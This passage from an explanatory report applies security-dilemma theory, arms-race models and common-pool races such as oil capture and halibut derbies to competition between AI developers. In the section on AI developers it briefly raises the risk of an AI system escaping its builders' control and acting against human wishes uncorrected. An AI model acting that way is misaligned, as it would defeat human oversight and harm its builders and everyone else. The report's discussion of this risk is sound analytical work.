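# Fear, scarcity and the security dilemma between AI developers

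## What the security dilemma is

A security dilemma arises when the steps one party takes to make itself safer make others less safe, so they respond in kind. This becomes a spiral when each side keeps seeing the other's latest defensive step as a threat and responding with its own. Scholars of international relations developed the idea of the security dilemma to explain why states with no hostile intentions toward each other still arm, and sometimes fight. Writers on artificial intelligence now apply it to the companies and governments that build the most capable AI systems.

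A British army memorandum of 1903 illustrates the security dilemma. Britain ruled India, Russia was expanding in Central Asia, and the War Office was worried about railways near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. The author, W. G. Nicholson, considered what would happen if either country built a line to Seistan, a district in that region. If only Britain built one, it would gain a defensive advantage at considerable cost. If only Russia did, it would gain an offensive advantage. If both built, the two lines would cancel out, and Britain would have spent a good deal of money to stay where it was, which was still much better than letting Russia build alone. So Nicholson favoured building. The American political scientist Robert Jervis reprinted the passage and, in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), pointed out that Nicholson had never considered the case in which neither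 side builds. Nicholson also called the British line defensive and the Russian line offensive, though both would have run to the same place and a Russian officer could have made the same argument with the names swapped.

The term comes from the political scientist John Herz. His *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma* (1950) describes groups that live side by side with no authority above them. Each worries that the others may attack or dominate it, so it acquires power to escape theirs. That makes the others less secure, and they prepare for the worst. Since nobody in such a world can ever feel entirely safe, "the vicious circle of security and power accumulation is on". The English historian Herbert Butterfield reached much the same idea at about the same time. According to *'To Put Oneself into the other Fellow's Place'* (2008), he saw no prospect of statesmen overcoming the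 suspicion the dilemma creates.

Most scholars now use Jervis's definition of the security dilemma, which is that many of the means by which a state tries to become more secure make other states less secure. He contrasted this with life inside a country, where a householder can put bars on the windows without endangering anyone else. Britain, however, needed a fleet large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, and any fleet that size could also raid other countries' coasts, stop their trade and cut off their colonies, whether or not Britain intended to.

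### Fear and greed

Fear is only one of the motives that set rivals against each other. In Thucydides' *History of the Peloponnesian War*, Athenian envoys defend their empire to the Spartans by naming three motives, above all fear, then honour and interest. The envoys had an obvious reason to put fear first, since it is the easiest of the three to excuse. But they also had grounds for fear, because by then so many of their subjects hated them that giving up the empire no longer looked safe, and any city that left would have gone over to Sparta.

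Hobbes made a similar division in *Leviathan* (1651). He wrote that people quarrel from competition, which makes them invade for gain, from diffidence (an old word for distrust), which makes them invade for safety, and from glory, which makes them fight over slights to their reputation. His account of diffidence is close to the modern theory. He argued that some people enjoy conquest and carry it further than their safety requires. Others would be glad "to be at ease within modest bounds", but they will not last long if they only defend themselves while the ambitious grow, so even a few conquerors can force everyone else to expand.

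Scholars now sort the parties into security seekers, which compete only because they fear others, and greedy parties, which would expand even if they felt safe. In *The Security Dilemma Revisited*, Glaser (1997) preferred "greedy" to the usual "expansionist" or "aggressive" because those words don't distinguish states that take territory out of fear from states that take it out of greed. A greedy state can also be afraid, so the labels do not separate frightened states from unafraid ones.

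The distinction matters because greedy and insecure rivals call for different treatment. The standard advice on a greedy state is to deter it with military strength and visible resolve. Glaser (2024) warned in *Fear Factor* that with an insecure rival "the solution is not so simple", because the forces that would deter a greedy state are what an insecure one fears. Mistaking either kind of rival for the other can do harm. Jervis observed that a state that arms heavily may only be nervous, in which case it will disarm if its neighbours conciliate it and match them if they confront it. But in the 1930s Britain, guided by the supposed lessons of the First World War, treated Hitler as a man with limited and legitimate grievances. That policy would have suited a Germany content with its borders, but with Hitler's Germany it "helped destroy Europe".

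### What makes the dilemma severe or mild

Herz attributed the dilemma to the absence of a common authority, a condition that hardly changes. Jervis asked why the dilemma is nevertheless much more severe at some times than at others, and he found two variables that explained much of the difference.

One is the offence-defence balance, meaning how easy it is to attack successfully compared with how easy it is to defend. It affects arms races by determining how much a state must spend on defence to offset each dollar its rival spends on forces that could attack. Suppose, for illustration, that one side adds 100 units of arms. If half a unit of defence offsets each unit of attack, the other side adds 50, the first answers with 25, and the additions shrink towards zero, for a total of 200. If it takes two units to offset each one, the replies are 200, 400, 800 and so on until one side runs out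 of money or starts a war. The balance also determines whether a state in a crisis does better to strike first or to wait.

The other variable is whether defensive weapons can be told from offensive ones. Forts with fixed guns cannot be used to invade a neighbour. Russia built its railways to a broader gauge than its neighbours', which complicated invasion in either direction. When the two kinds of weapon can be told apart, contented states can recognise each other, get some warning when a neighbour starts buying the means of attack, and sign treaties that ban those means. Often they can't be. Anti-aircraft missiles look purely defensive, but Egypt needed them to cover the battlefield when it attacked Israel in 1973.

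Combining the two variables gives four situations.

| | Offence has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Defensive and offensive arms look alike** | Doubly dangerous. Contented states buy the same arms as aggressors, and attacking looks like the best protection. | The dilemma operates, but one side's arms add more to its own safety than they take from the other's. Most of history comes closest to this. |
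| **Defensive and offensive arms look different** | No dilemma, but aggression is still possible. Contented states can arm without threatening anyone, and they get warning of attack. | Doubly stable. Contented states have no use for offensive arms, so an aggressor gives itself away by buying them. |

Before 1914, Europe's leaders believed that attack had a great advantage and saw little difference between offensive and defensive preparations, so they behaved as though they were in the most dangerous of these boxes. In fact, trenches and machine guns gave the defender an overwhelming advantage. Jervis argued that if the governments had understood the weapons they already owned, they would have been in the safest box, and Germany and France could both have made themselves secure behind strong defences.

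Lynn-Jones (2001), in *Does Offense-Defense Theory Have a Future?*, collected the standard objections to this scheme: nobody can sort weapons into offensive and defensive, states misjudge the balance, other factors matter more, and defence always has the edge, so the balance explains little. Some critics had also tested the theory against battle outcomes and the frequency of wars, and concluded that it failed. Lynn-Jones thought many of the usual objections weak, but he also thought scholars should stop looking for a single balance and admit that they had several theories. Rosato (2026), in *Competition Under the Security Dilemma*, rejects the approach more thoroughly, arguing that great powers are always in the dilemma and that it almost invariably drives them to compete. If he is right, a change in technology that favours the defender will do much less for peace than Jervis hoped.

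### Two games that look alike

Two rivals who both arm may be in a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game, also called a stag hunt. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by competing whatever the other does, though both prefer mutual restraint to mutual competition. In an assurance game, each side prefers restraint if the other restrains, and competes only if it expects competition. The name "stag hunt" comes from a story in Rousseau, in which hunters who cooperate will catch a stag and all eat well, but if one of them runs off after a rabbit, the others get nothing. Every hunter prefers stag to rabbit, but one may still chase the rabbit because he suspects that another is about to, and if he voices this suspicion, he gives the others a reason to go first.

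In an assurance game such as the stag hunt, each side only needs to be confident about what the other will do, because neither wants to cheat. In a prisoner's dilemma, confidence makes matters worse, because a side that is sure of its rival's restraint has the best opportunity to exploit it. The parties must instead make cheating less rewarding, or expect to deal with each other so often that cheating once is not worth losing later cooperation. Jervis argued that a prisoner's dilemma repeated indefinitely behaves much like a stag hunt, and that the same things help in both games: smaller losses for the side that is cheated, smaller gains from cheating, larger gains from mutual restraint, and a stronger expectation that the other side will cooperate. In a stag hunt, how much confidence each hunter needs in the others depends on the size of the payoffs.

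Nicholson's memorandum doesn't show whether Britain and Russia were in a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma in 1903, because he left out the case that would decide it. It was a stag hunt if Britain preferred having no railways at all to having the only one, and a prisoner's dilemma if Britain preferred having the only one.

Whether a rivalry is a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma does not depend only on what one party wants. Glaser noted that a pure security seeker facing a greedy rival will see some value in expanding for safety, and so acquires the preferences of a prisoner's dilemma. Some of his game theorist colleagues objected that a player's payoffs should not change with the opponent's identity, and he granted that a better treatment would need a game played over several periods. Even so, a rivalry can in fact be a stag hunt while both sides play it as a prisoner's dilemma, because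 each believes the other is greedy.

### Three kinds of scarcity

Jervis wrote that a hunter in the stag hunt who will starve unless he eats today is likely to take the rabbit instead of waiting for the stag, even if he trusts his companions, while people who are "well-fed" can wait and see. This suggests that rivals with plenty would have less reason to race, though whether that is true depends on what they are short of.

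Ordinary goods such as food, housing and medicine are scarce in the simplest way. An economy can make more of them, and one family can have plenty without leaving another with less.

Inputs are the things a party needs to produce or to fight. For AI, the main ones are chips and the electricity to run them, together called compute. Supply can grow, but factories and power stations take years to build, and in the meantime whatever one buyer secures is unavailable to others. Fear makes this kind of shortage worse, because a party that expects trouble wants to control its supplies, not just buy them. This was part of the reason Japan expanded into China and Southeast Asia before the Second World War. Jervis argued that an authority able to guarantee access in wartime would have removed that motive, but no such authority existed.

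Rank and relative power are positional goods, meaning their supply is fixed or nearly fixed, so growth cannot provide them to everyone. Hobbes observed that two people who want the same thing "which nevertheless they cannot both enjoy" become enemies, and first place is the clearest example of such a thing.

Whether safety is scarce depends partly on whether attack or defence is easier. Everyone can be safe at once where defence is easy, but where attack is easy, a party is safe only if it is stronger than its neighbours, so they can't all be safe. People can also make safety scarce by the way they define it. A French spokesman in 1930 counted the world's respect for his nation as part of its security, and a state that thinks like that will compete for security however good its fortifications are.

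### The AI developers

In this report, an AI developer is either a company that builds the most capable AI models or a state that sponsors or directs such work. The companies include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI in the United States and DeepSeek and Alibaba in China. The states that matter most are the United States and China.

People compare AI developers' rivalry to an arms race because the reasoning resembles Nicholson's. Each developer can argue that it will be much worse off if it alone slows down, and that if everyone presses on, it will at least have kept up. The stakes seem high because many of those involved expect the work to lead to superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds human ability in almost every field, and suspect that whoever gets there first could turn the lead into lasting economic or military power. American officials and scientists had a similar quarrel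 about the hydrogen bomb. Advocates of a crash programme thought a Soviet lead would be catastrophic, while opponents thought the country had a large enough margin of safety to survive one.

The comparison is inexact in places. Companies also want customers and investors, a motive Hobbes would have classed as competition rather than diffidence. An AI model can be a commercial product, a research tool and a weapon, so it is hard for a rival to judge what a new one is for. Unlike a railway to Seistan, an AI system might also escape its builders' control. Many AI researchers take seriously the possibility that a system could act against human wishes and nobody could correct it, which would harm the winner of the race as well as everyone else.

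## How fear turns peaceful rivals into competitors

In an assurance game, restraint is the better choice for a rival only if it is confident enough that the other will also hold back. In a simple example, rivals A and B each choose whether to hold back or race without seeing the other's choice.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | A gets 4, B gets 4 | A gets 0, B gets 3 |
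| **A races** | A gets 3, B gets 0 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

Let p be A's estimate of the chance that B will hold back. If A holds back, it gets 4 with probability p and nothing otherwise, so its expected payoff is 4p. If A races, it gets 3 with probability p and 2 otherwise, so its expected payoff is 2 + p. Holding back is at least as good as racing when 4p ≥ 2 + p, or p ≥ 2/3. If A puts the chance at 60 per cent, it will race, expecting 2.6 instead of 2.4, even though it likes mutual restraint best and thinks B will probably hold back. If B reasons the same way, both race and each gets 2 instead of the 4 it would have got if both had held back.

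Suppose better defences raise the payoff of a party that holds back against a racing rival from 0 to 1. Holding back is then worth 1 + 3p, and the threshold falls to 1/2. A still thinks B is 60 per cent likely to hold back, but A now holds back too because it would lose less if B raced.

Jervis thought that the fear of being exploited drives the security dilemma more than anything else. One of his examples was the white minority in Rhodesia, now Zimbabwe, in the 1970s. He supposed that they would all stay if most of the others did, but that if they expected an exodus, each would want to be among the first to leave, since late leavers would get less for their property. Guaranteeing fair payment to anyone who left could therefore persuade more of them to stay. Vulnerability also explains why Britain and Austria behaved differently after the Napoleonic Wars. Britain was hard to invade and could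 let an aggressor show its intentions before responding, while Austria, surrounded by strong powers, claimed a right to interfere in its neighbours' affairs. Making a state less vulnerable does not always make its neighbours safer, because a state that becomes safe by being stronger than everyone else can also threaten them.

The threshold in this game also falls to 1/2 if mutual restraint is worth 5, if racing alone is worth only 2, or if mutual racing is worth only 1. But if racing alone were worth 5, the game would become a prisoner's dilemma, and holding back would never be the better choice, however sure A was that B would hold back.

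### Reciprocal fear

So far A's estimate of B has been a fixed number, but it depends partly on what A thinks B expects of A. The economist Thomas Schelling analysed this problem in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958), a RAND Corporation paper that also forms a chapter of his book *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980). He imagined a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer that the burglar simply leave, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, or because he thinks the other expects him to shoot.

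Schelling wanted to know whether two people who reasoned correctly could end up shooting out of fear of each other. He gave each side a payoff of 1 if neither attacks, 0 if both attack, 0.5 if it attacks alone and −0.5 if only the other side attacks. He then supposed that each side has some chance of attacking when it shouldn't, through a mistake or an irrational leader, and that both sides know these probabilities.

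These two risks do not amplify each other. If each is 20 per cent, a side that intends to hold back has an expected payoff of 0.64, while one that intends to attack has an expected payoff of 0.4. Both therefore hold back, and the risk stays at 20 per cent. Once either risk passes 50 per cent, both sides attack. Each side's guesses about what the other thinks it will do add no further risk, because everyone can see whether the original risk is big enough to justify an attack.

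Fear does compound if it makes mistakes more likely. A frightened householder is more likely to fire by accident, which frightens the burglar and makes him more likely to fire too. Schelling found the same effect in warning systems. Radar operators can mistake a seagull for a bomber or a bomber for a seagull, and on a given budget they can reduce one error only by accepting more of the other. A government that grows more afraid of attack will generally accept more false alarms, which makes it more likely to launch by mistake, and its rival then has reason to do the same. Each government responds sensibly to the other, yet both would be safer if they agreed to make their warning systems less sensitive.

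Schelling concluded that a party can gain by making its rival less vulnerable. He compared rivals to two wary business partners who each keep a padlock on a shared vault. If one can't afford a padlock, the other should buy him one, because otherwise they can't do business. Similarly, a state may benefit from paying for its rival's warning system, or from visibly weakening its own ability to attack by surprise.

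### Richardson's equations

Schelling noted that a pair of differential equations would describe the nervous householder and burglar. Lewis Fry Richardson, an English physicist and Quaker who had served with an ambulance unit in the First World War, had already written such a pair for nations. His fullest account is *Arms and Insecurity*, which came out in 1960, after his death. If x and y are the amounts two countries spend on arms, then:

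dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

The left-hand side of each equation is the rate at which a country's spending changes. The terms ky and lx represent fear, since each country arms faster the more its rival spends. The terms −ax and −by represent cost, since the more a country already spends, the harder it is to spend more. The constants g and h represent grievances and ambitions that would make a country arm even against an unarmed neighbour. Negative values represent goodwill.

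The race settles down if cost restrains the two sides more than fear drives them, which means ab is greater than kl. If the fear terms k and l are 1, the cost terms a and b are 2, and the grievances g and h are both 10, each country ends up spending 10. If k and l are 2 and a and b are 1, spending rises without limit. If the countries in this second case feel goodwill instead, with g and h at −10, there is a tipping point at 10 each. They race if both spend more than that and disarm if both spend less. The equations also imply that disarmament will not last while grievances remain, because g and h push spending up again from zero.

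Richardson tried the equations on the years from 1909 to 1913, comparing France and Russia with Germany and Austria-Hungary. He assumed that the two blocs had the same fear and cost terms. Added together, the equations then predict that each year's increase in the blocs' combined budgets, plotted against the total, should lie on a straight line. The combined budgets rose from about £199 million to £289 million, in yearly steps of about £6 million, £10 million, £24 million and £50 million. These steps lay close to a line that reached zero at a total of about £194 million. On Richardson's assumptions, the line's upward slope meant that fear outweighed cost, and the 1909 total meant that Europe was already just past its tipping point.

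This is much weaker evidence than the neat line suggests. Richardson had four points and could adjust two numbers to fit them. Adding the budgets together also hid whether one bloc was responding to the other. Two blocs that ignored each other and raised spending at the same rate for domestic reasons would have produced the same line. The figures leave out Britain, whose naval race with Germany ran through the same years, and the equations have no term for the outbreak of war. So the budgets are consistent with a spiral but do not show that there was one. Richardson himself thought his equations described what people would do if they did not stop to think.

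### A small chance of a greedy rival

Stopping to think may not help, as Baliga and Sjöström (2004) showed in *Arms Races and Negotiations*. Like Schelling, they started with a small risk, but they assumed that neither side can tell how large a risk its particular rival poses. Each country knows what it would give up by arming, in money and other goals, but knows only the range of what its rival might give up.

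In their game, a country that stays unarmed while its rival arms suffers a large loss, d. A country that arms pays its own cost, c, and also gets a small gain, μ, if its rival has not armed. If neither arms, both get 0. Every possible cost is smaller than d, so every country would rather arm than stay unarmed against an armed rival. A country whose cost is below μ is greedy and arms whatever its rival does. All the others prefer that neither country arms.

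Suppose that d is 10, μ is 0.1, and a country's cost is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 5. Only 2 per cent of countries are greedy. But a 2 per cent chance of facing an armed rival makes arming worthwhile for any country whose cost is below about 0.3, which adds another 4 per cent of countries. With the chance now at 6 per cent, countries with costs up to about 0.7 should arm as well. The chance rises to 14 per cent, then 29, then 60, and at the next step every country arms. No government has to see a weapon for this to happen, because each can work through the steps before it decides. Every country ends up in an arms race, though 98 per cent of them would have preferred to avoid it and armed only for fear of being the only one unarmed.

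Whether the fear spreads this far depends on how many countries are nearly greedy. Let F(c) be the chance that a rival's cost is c or less. Everyone arms if F(c) times d is at least c for every possible cost c, a requirement Baliga and Sjöström call the multiplier condition. If the 98 per cent in the example all had costs between 3 and 5, a 2 per cent risk would not persuade any of them to arm, and the process would stop at the first step. Both countries could then hold back, but they might not, because any country that expected its rival to arm would still arm.

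A small chance of greed can therefore start a race only if countries are also quite unsure how close to greedy their rivals are. Baliga and Sjöström also found that the fear cannot spread if one side's preferences are common knowledge, meaning both sides know them, know that the other knows them, and so on. This gives a peaceful country a reason to be open about itself even when it can't tell what its rival wants, because a rival that no longer fears it has less reason to arm.

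### When talking helps

Baliga and Sjöström found that promises could carry information even in a treaty that nobody can enforce, although every country, greedy or not, has a reason to promise peace because it wants its rival to stay unarmed. In their model, each country announces that it is a "dove" or a "hawk" before deciding whether to arm. Countries with a high cost of arming, the great majority when greed is rare, say dove. So do the toughest countries, including all the greedy ones. Countries in between, which are fairly tough but not greedy, say hawk.

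| | Rival says dove | Rival says hawk |
|---|---|---|
| **Country says dove** | Peaceful countries hold back, the toughest arm | Both arm |
| **Country says hawk** | Both arm | Neither arms |

No country gains by changing its announcement. A peaceful country says "dove" because that gives it the best chance of an unarmed rival. The toughest countries say "dove" for the same reason, then arm against any rival that believed them. A fairly tough country mainly wants to match its rival, and saying "hawk" guarantees that it will know what its rival is going to do. If both say "hawk", each learns that the other is not one of the toughest, and they can safely hold back.

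Talk works by removing the fairly tough countries from the group that says "dove". This leaves a gap between the costs of the toughest countries and those of the peaceful ones, and fear can't spread across it, just as it couldn't when everyone but the greedy had costs between 3 and 5. An arms race was certain without talk, but with talk the chance of one shrinks towards zero as greedy countries become rarer.

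Peaceful countries that rely on messages to avoid an arms race will sometimes trust a greedy one, which arms against them. Baliga and Sjöström showed that no exchange of messages can prevent this, since a greedy country will never give itself away. Talk can also fail because both sides ignore the messages, and another way of sorting hawks from doves avoids an arms race only about half the time. Talk doesn't help in a true prisoner's dilemma, which rivals may be in if striking first brings a big enough advantage. It won't prevent Schelling's false alarms either, since those come from faulty warnings and can happen between countries that fully understand each other's wishes.

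### Gestures that cost something

A party can reassure a rival by doing something a greedy party would not do, instead of making promises. The political scientist Andrew Kydd defines trust as one side's estimate of the probability that the other is a security seeker. In *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000), he concluded that trustworthy parties can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation. They usually should be, because both kinds lose equally if a rival exploits them, but a greedy party that cooperates also gives up the chance to exploit its rival.

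*Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes, 2020) presents Kydd's model with simple payoffs. A security seeker gets 2 from mutual cooperation, 1 from exploiting a rival, 0 from mutual competition and −1 from being exploited. A greedy party gets 1 from mutual cooperation and 2 from exploiting a rival, and its other payoffs are the same. The sides play twice, and the first round is worth only a fraction of the second.

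If there were only one round, a security seeker would need at least 50 per cent trust to cooperate. Suppose instead that there are two rounds, the first worth half as much as the second, and that it has only 20 per cent trust. If it cooperates in the first round, it has an expected loss of 0.2 in that round, because its rival is probably greedy. But if the rival is also a security seeker and cooperates, they recognise each other and each get 2 in the second round. The 20 per cent chance of this adds 0.4, for an expected total of 0.2, compared with 0.1 for competing from the start. A greedy party that cooperated in the first round would have an expected loss of 0.3 in that round and an expected gain of 0.4 from exploiting a deceived rival in the second, for a total of 0.1. It can expect 0.2 by competing from the start. So only a security seeker cooperates in the first round, and each side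 can infer that a rival who cooperates is a security seeker.

The gesture works only within a range of sizes. If the first round were worth only a tenth of the second, a greedy party would cooperate in it to hide its motives, because it would give up little by doing so. If the two rounds were worth the same, a security seeker with so little trust would not take the risk. At 20 per cent trust, the gesture works when the first round is worth between 0.4 and about 0.67 of the second, and at 10 per cent trust the range is only 0.2 to 0.25. Kydd proved that some range always works, so security seekers can reach cooperation "no matter how mistrustful they are to begin with".

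Offensive realists, who hold that states must always assume the worst of each other, doubt that real governments can find this range. They argue that frightened states will think any meaningful gesture too dangerous, and that greedy states will also make any gesture that is safe. Yoder and Haynes tested the model on volunteers in a laboratory. As Kydd predicted, peaceful players recognised each other best when the first-round stakes were neither very small nor very large. But they cooperated much less often than the model predicts, they remained unsure of each other even after the most convincing gestures, and low initial trust did far more damage than it predicts. The results may not apply to governments, but they suggest that people discount good evidence of peaceful intentions.

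Arming can also make a rival more suspicious. A government that knows it has no plans to attack may think that its neighbour already feels safe. If the neighbour then buys more weapons, the government will suspect greed, since a country that felt safe would not need them. Glaser noted in *The Security Dilemma Revisited* that the government need only think it possible that its neighbour feels safe. This explains how a spiral can make reasonable governments more suspicious over time. Simply assuming the worst does not explain it, because a government that has learned nothing new has no reason to change its mind.

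### The case for deterrence

Kydd's gestures and Baliga and Sjöström's messages help most when the rival is a security seeker. During the Cold War, people who took the spiral view blamed wars on mutual distrust and wanted the United States to avoid alarming the Soviet Union, while those who took the deterrence view blamed wars on failing to frighten an aggressor and wanted the United States to be tough. Baliga and Sjöström acknowledged that their game could not settle this argument, because they had assumed that distrust was the problem. They also conceded that an arms race might prevent a war by making its consequences too severe.

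The game at the start of this section shows why the deterrence view is reasonable. A greedy rival always races. If A thinks there is more than a one in three chance that B is greedy, A should race, even if B would certainly hold back if it were not greedy. Britain's misjudgement of Hitler shows the danger of mistaking a greedy rival for a peaceful one. In 1935 Britain accepted his promise to limit the German fleet to 35 per cent of the size of the British fleet, a promise he did not intend to keep. The political scientist Randall Schweller went further and argued that where a state is greedy there is no security dilemma, since its neighbours are right to arm. Glaser disagreed because greedy states can also be afraid, so arms that deter one may also make it feel less safe and compete harder.

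The disagreement may partly be about different situations. In a spiral, each side becomes more aggressive when it expects aggression from the other, while deterrence requires it to back down. Baliga and Sjöström (2019), in *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict*, modelled rivals bargaining under the threat of conflict and found that either can happen. Expecting aggression makes a side more aggressive when conflict would do little damage and moving first brings a large advantage. Otherwise, it makes a side more cautious. If this is right, reassurance matters most in the first case, and showing strength makes more sense when war would be ruinous for everyone.

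### Whether more offence is always worse

Bressler, Trager and Dafoe argue in *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* that things do not get steadily worse as attack becomes easier, contrary to what Jervis's argument about offence and defence seems to imply. In their model, two equally matched states choose how much to spend on arms and whether to attack. The winner of a war takes the loser's resources and never needs to arm against it again.

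When defence has a great advantage, a few arms are enough to deter an attack, so peace costs little. As attack gets easier, each state has to spend more to deter the other, and both grow poorer even if there is no war. Eventually deterrence fails and they fight. Up to this point the model matches the usual view. But if attack becomes easier still, states do better, for two reasons. Extra arms add most to a state's chance of winning when attack and defence are evenly balanced, so states spend less on arms once attackers have a clear edge. Wars also become shorter because attacks are more likely to succeed. States therefore do best when defence is strong, worst in the middle, and somewhat better again when attack is very easy.

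Bressler and colleagues give the example of Japan, where warlords fought for more than a century because none could conquer and hold much territory. New weapons and better organised armies then allowed three successive leaders to unite the country, and a long peace followed. In China, the king of Qin ended a much longer period of warring states in a nine-year campaign, using improved siege methods.

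The model still predicts more war as attack gets easier, so this result does not undermine the idea that fear grows too. The result concerns the total cost of the rivalry, including the savings from not having to arm once one side has won. That total is an average over winners and losers, and the loser in the model is eliminated and gets nothing from then on, so the average would do little to reassure a state that cares mainly about its own survival. Bressler and colleagues also caution that uniting by agreement is better than uniting by conquest, and that governments have often overestimated how easy attack would be. Austria-Hungary in 1914, Germany in 1941 and Iraq in 1980 all invaded a neighbour expecting a quick victory, and each ended up fighting a war of attrition for years.

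## How fear of loss leads to grabbing and first strikes

Rivals can end up in a race without weapons if they both want something that the first to move can take. Suppose that 100 barrels of oil lie under the land of two neighbours, A and B. A barrel is worth 10 now and 12 next year, after allowing for the cost of waiting. Someone who owned all the land would wait and earn 1,200. But oil flows towards whichever well is pumping, so neither neighbour owns any particular barrel until it reaches the surface. If A leaves a barrel in the ground and has an even chance of getting it next year, that barrel is worth 6 to A, compared with 10 if A pumps it today. B faces the same choice, so both pump now and earn 500 each, which is 200 less in total than if they had both waited.

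Fear is only part of the reason. If A were certain that B would wait, A could pump all 100 barrels now and earn 1,000, far more than the 600 it would get from half the oil next year. This makes the situation a prisoner's dilemma. If next year's price were 24 instead of 12, half the oil would be worth 1,200 to a patient neighbour, and they would be in an assurance game, where each would pump early only because the other might. A should wait if it thinks there is at least a 71 per cent chance that B will wait too. If either is less sure than that, both may pump now and lose 1,400 of a possible 2,400.

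Dividing the oil would solve the problem in both cases. If A owned 50 barrels that B couldn't reach, A would wait whatever B did. The division has to be fairly safe, though not perfectly so. If the price next year is 12, a barrel left in the ground is worth 12 times the chance of still having it, so waiting pays only if that chance is at least 83 per cent. Even a sole owner would pump early if there were a one in five chance that somebody would take the oil first.

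### The rule of capture

Early American oil law put landowners in A's position. Under the rule of capture, oil belonged to whoever brought it to the surface, even if it had flowed from under a neighbour's land. In the *Arkansas Law Review*, the legal scholar Norvell cites an account that traces the rule to an 1889 Pennsylvania Supreme Court decision. He says it encouraged each owner to drill as many wells as possible, and pump as fast as possible, just to get a "fair share" of the common pool.

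Lovejoy (1936), in *The Rule of Capture*, described the same pressure while the industry still faced it. An owner had to match his neighbours' drilling instead of following his own business needs, and he had no legal remedy if he fell behind and they drained his land. At Spindletop in Texas, this pressure led owners to pack derricks together along a strip called Boiler Avenue. GEO ExPro's *Who Owns the Oil* uses a photograph of the strip to illustrate the wasted wells and poor recovery that the rule produced.

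The neighbours in the example lose money only by selling too early, but real drillers also lost oil. Natural gas or water under pressure pushes oil towards a well, and an operator in charge of a whole field can use that pressure carefully. According to Resources' *Oil and the Law of Capture*, the rush wasted the pressure, so much of the oil stayed underground for good or cost far more to recover. Prices also swung between very low and very high.

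Owners could have avoided most of this through unitisation, in which one operator runs the whole field and everyone shares the proceeds. *The Influence of Private Contractual Failure on Regulation* (Libecap and Wiggins, 1985) studied attempts to unitise fields in Texas, Oklahoma and on federal land in Wyoming between 1948 and 1975. Private negotiations broke down despite the large potential gains. Owners who know that a deal would increase the total can still disagree about their shares, and an owner who thinks his land sits over the best part of the field may prefer to keep pumping. In Oklahoma and Texas in the late 1920s and early 1930s, the more common solution was a cap on each field's output, divided among the producers.

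### Fishing seasons that lasted days

Alaska's halibut fishery shows what happened when people in this position did get secure shares. Kotlarov (2018), in *Development and Evolution of the Alaska Halibut and Sablefish Fisheries*, explains that managers limited the year's total catch and shortened the season to stay within the limit. No boat had a right to any part of that limit, so a fisher who took his time left more for everyone else. Faster fishing led to a shorter season, which gave everyone a reason to fish even faster. Joining in was cheap, since almost any vessel would do, including an open skiff with a few lines of hooks. The season lasted about 125 days in 1975 and about 25 in 1980, and by the late 1980s thousands of boats were racing each other for two or three days. According to EDF's *United States Alaska Halibut and Sablefish Fixed Gear Individual Fishing Quota Program*, a summary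 by an environmental group that campaigns for fishing quotas, boats in the last years of this system landed the whole limit of about 43 million pounds in a few days.

The race made the fishery poorer and more dangerous. Boats delivered their fish all at once, so most of it went to market frozen and sold for less. Crews abandoned gear that went on killing an average of 1.82 million pounds of halibut a year, by Kotlarov's figures. They also had to go out during the opening whatever the weather. Canada's season shrank from 60 days to six in about ten years, and in parliamentary testimony recorded on openparliament.ca, a member of the halibut commission recalled a storm in about 1987 in which nine boats and three lives were lost.

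As one remedy, the regional fishery council voted in 1983 for a three-year ban on new boats. The federal budget office argued that a ban alone would not end the race, and the Secretary of Commerce rejected the ban. The objection makes sense, because the boats already in the fishery would still have had to race one another for the fish.

In 1995 the government gave fishers individual quotas instead. Someone who held 1 per cent of the shares in an area could land 1 per cent of that year's limit there, at any time in the season. Buyers had to report landings, which officials subtracted from each holder's quota. NOAA Fisheries' *Season Dates for Fishing under the Individual Fishing Quota (IFQ) Program* (2024) shows that the 1995 season ran from 15 March to 15 November. In its *1995 Annual Report* (1995), the International Pacific Halibut Commission (IPHC), which the United States and Canada run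 together, mentioned less waste, higher prices and an end to the chaos of the short openings. Kotlarov reports that deaths and vessel losses fell significantly over the next six years and that lost gear killed about 90 per cent less halibut. Before the quotas, boats had exceeded the limit in some areas by as much as 7.6 per cent. Afterwards, they averaged 6 per cent below it.

A neighbouring fishery makes it less likely that some general change in the industry was responsible. The commission also sets rules for the waters off the American Pacific Northwest, where the main commercial fishery did not get individual quotas. The Federal Register (1995) notice that announced the eight-month season elsewhere gave these waters one-day openings, the first lasting ten hours. IPHC (2017) was still calling the fishery a "derby", and as many as 97 boats a year had taken part since 2012. The comparison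 isn't perfect, since this fishery is much smaller than Alaska's, but both catch the same fish.

The quotas also caused problems. The government gave them free to vessel owners and leaseholders who had landed fish between 1988 and 1990, so those people got a windfall and newcomers had to buy quota. Some remote villages lost landings and jobs. The plan also made the race worse before ending it, because fishers expected the government to base quotas on past catches. New boats joined, and some kept fishing at a loss to build up a record. Any agreement that divides something according to what each party already has, whether fish, arms or computing power, gives the parties a reason to acquire more before it takes effect.

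### When insecurity slows extraction

*Ownership Risk, Investment, and the Use of Natural Resources* (Bohn and Deacon, 1997) shows that insecure ownership can speed up or slow down the use of a resource, depending on how much an owner must invest first. In the model, an owner faces some chance each year of losing the asset to a government, a thief or a bad court. The owner counts next year's income only in proportion to the chance of receiving it, so the risk works like a higher interest rate. A high interest rate is a reason to sell trees now instead of letting them grow, but also a reason not to build an oil well.

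Suppose the 100 barrels have a single owner but there is no well yet. A well costs 800 and will bring up oil worth 500 this year and 500 next year. A secure owner drills and earns 200. If there is an even chance that someone will seize the well at the end of the first year, the expected income is 750, which doesn't cover the cost, so the owner doesn't drill.

Bohn and Deacon tested this by building an index of how secure ownership was in each country. They based it on the type of government and the frequency of revolutions, assassinations and other upheavals, and weighted each factor by how strongly it was associated with low investment across the economy. They then compared the index with records of forests and oil.

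| | What went with greater security (one standard deviation on the index) |
|---|---|
| **Forests** (71 countries, 1980–85) | Less deforestation. The difference in forest stock over five years was 2.3 per cent, about half the average change. |
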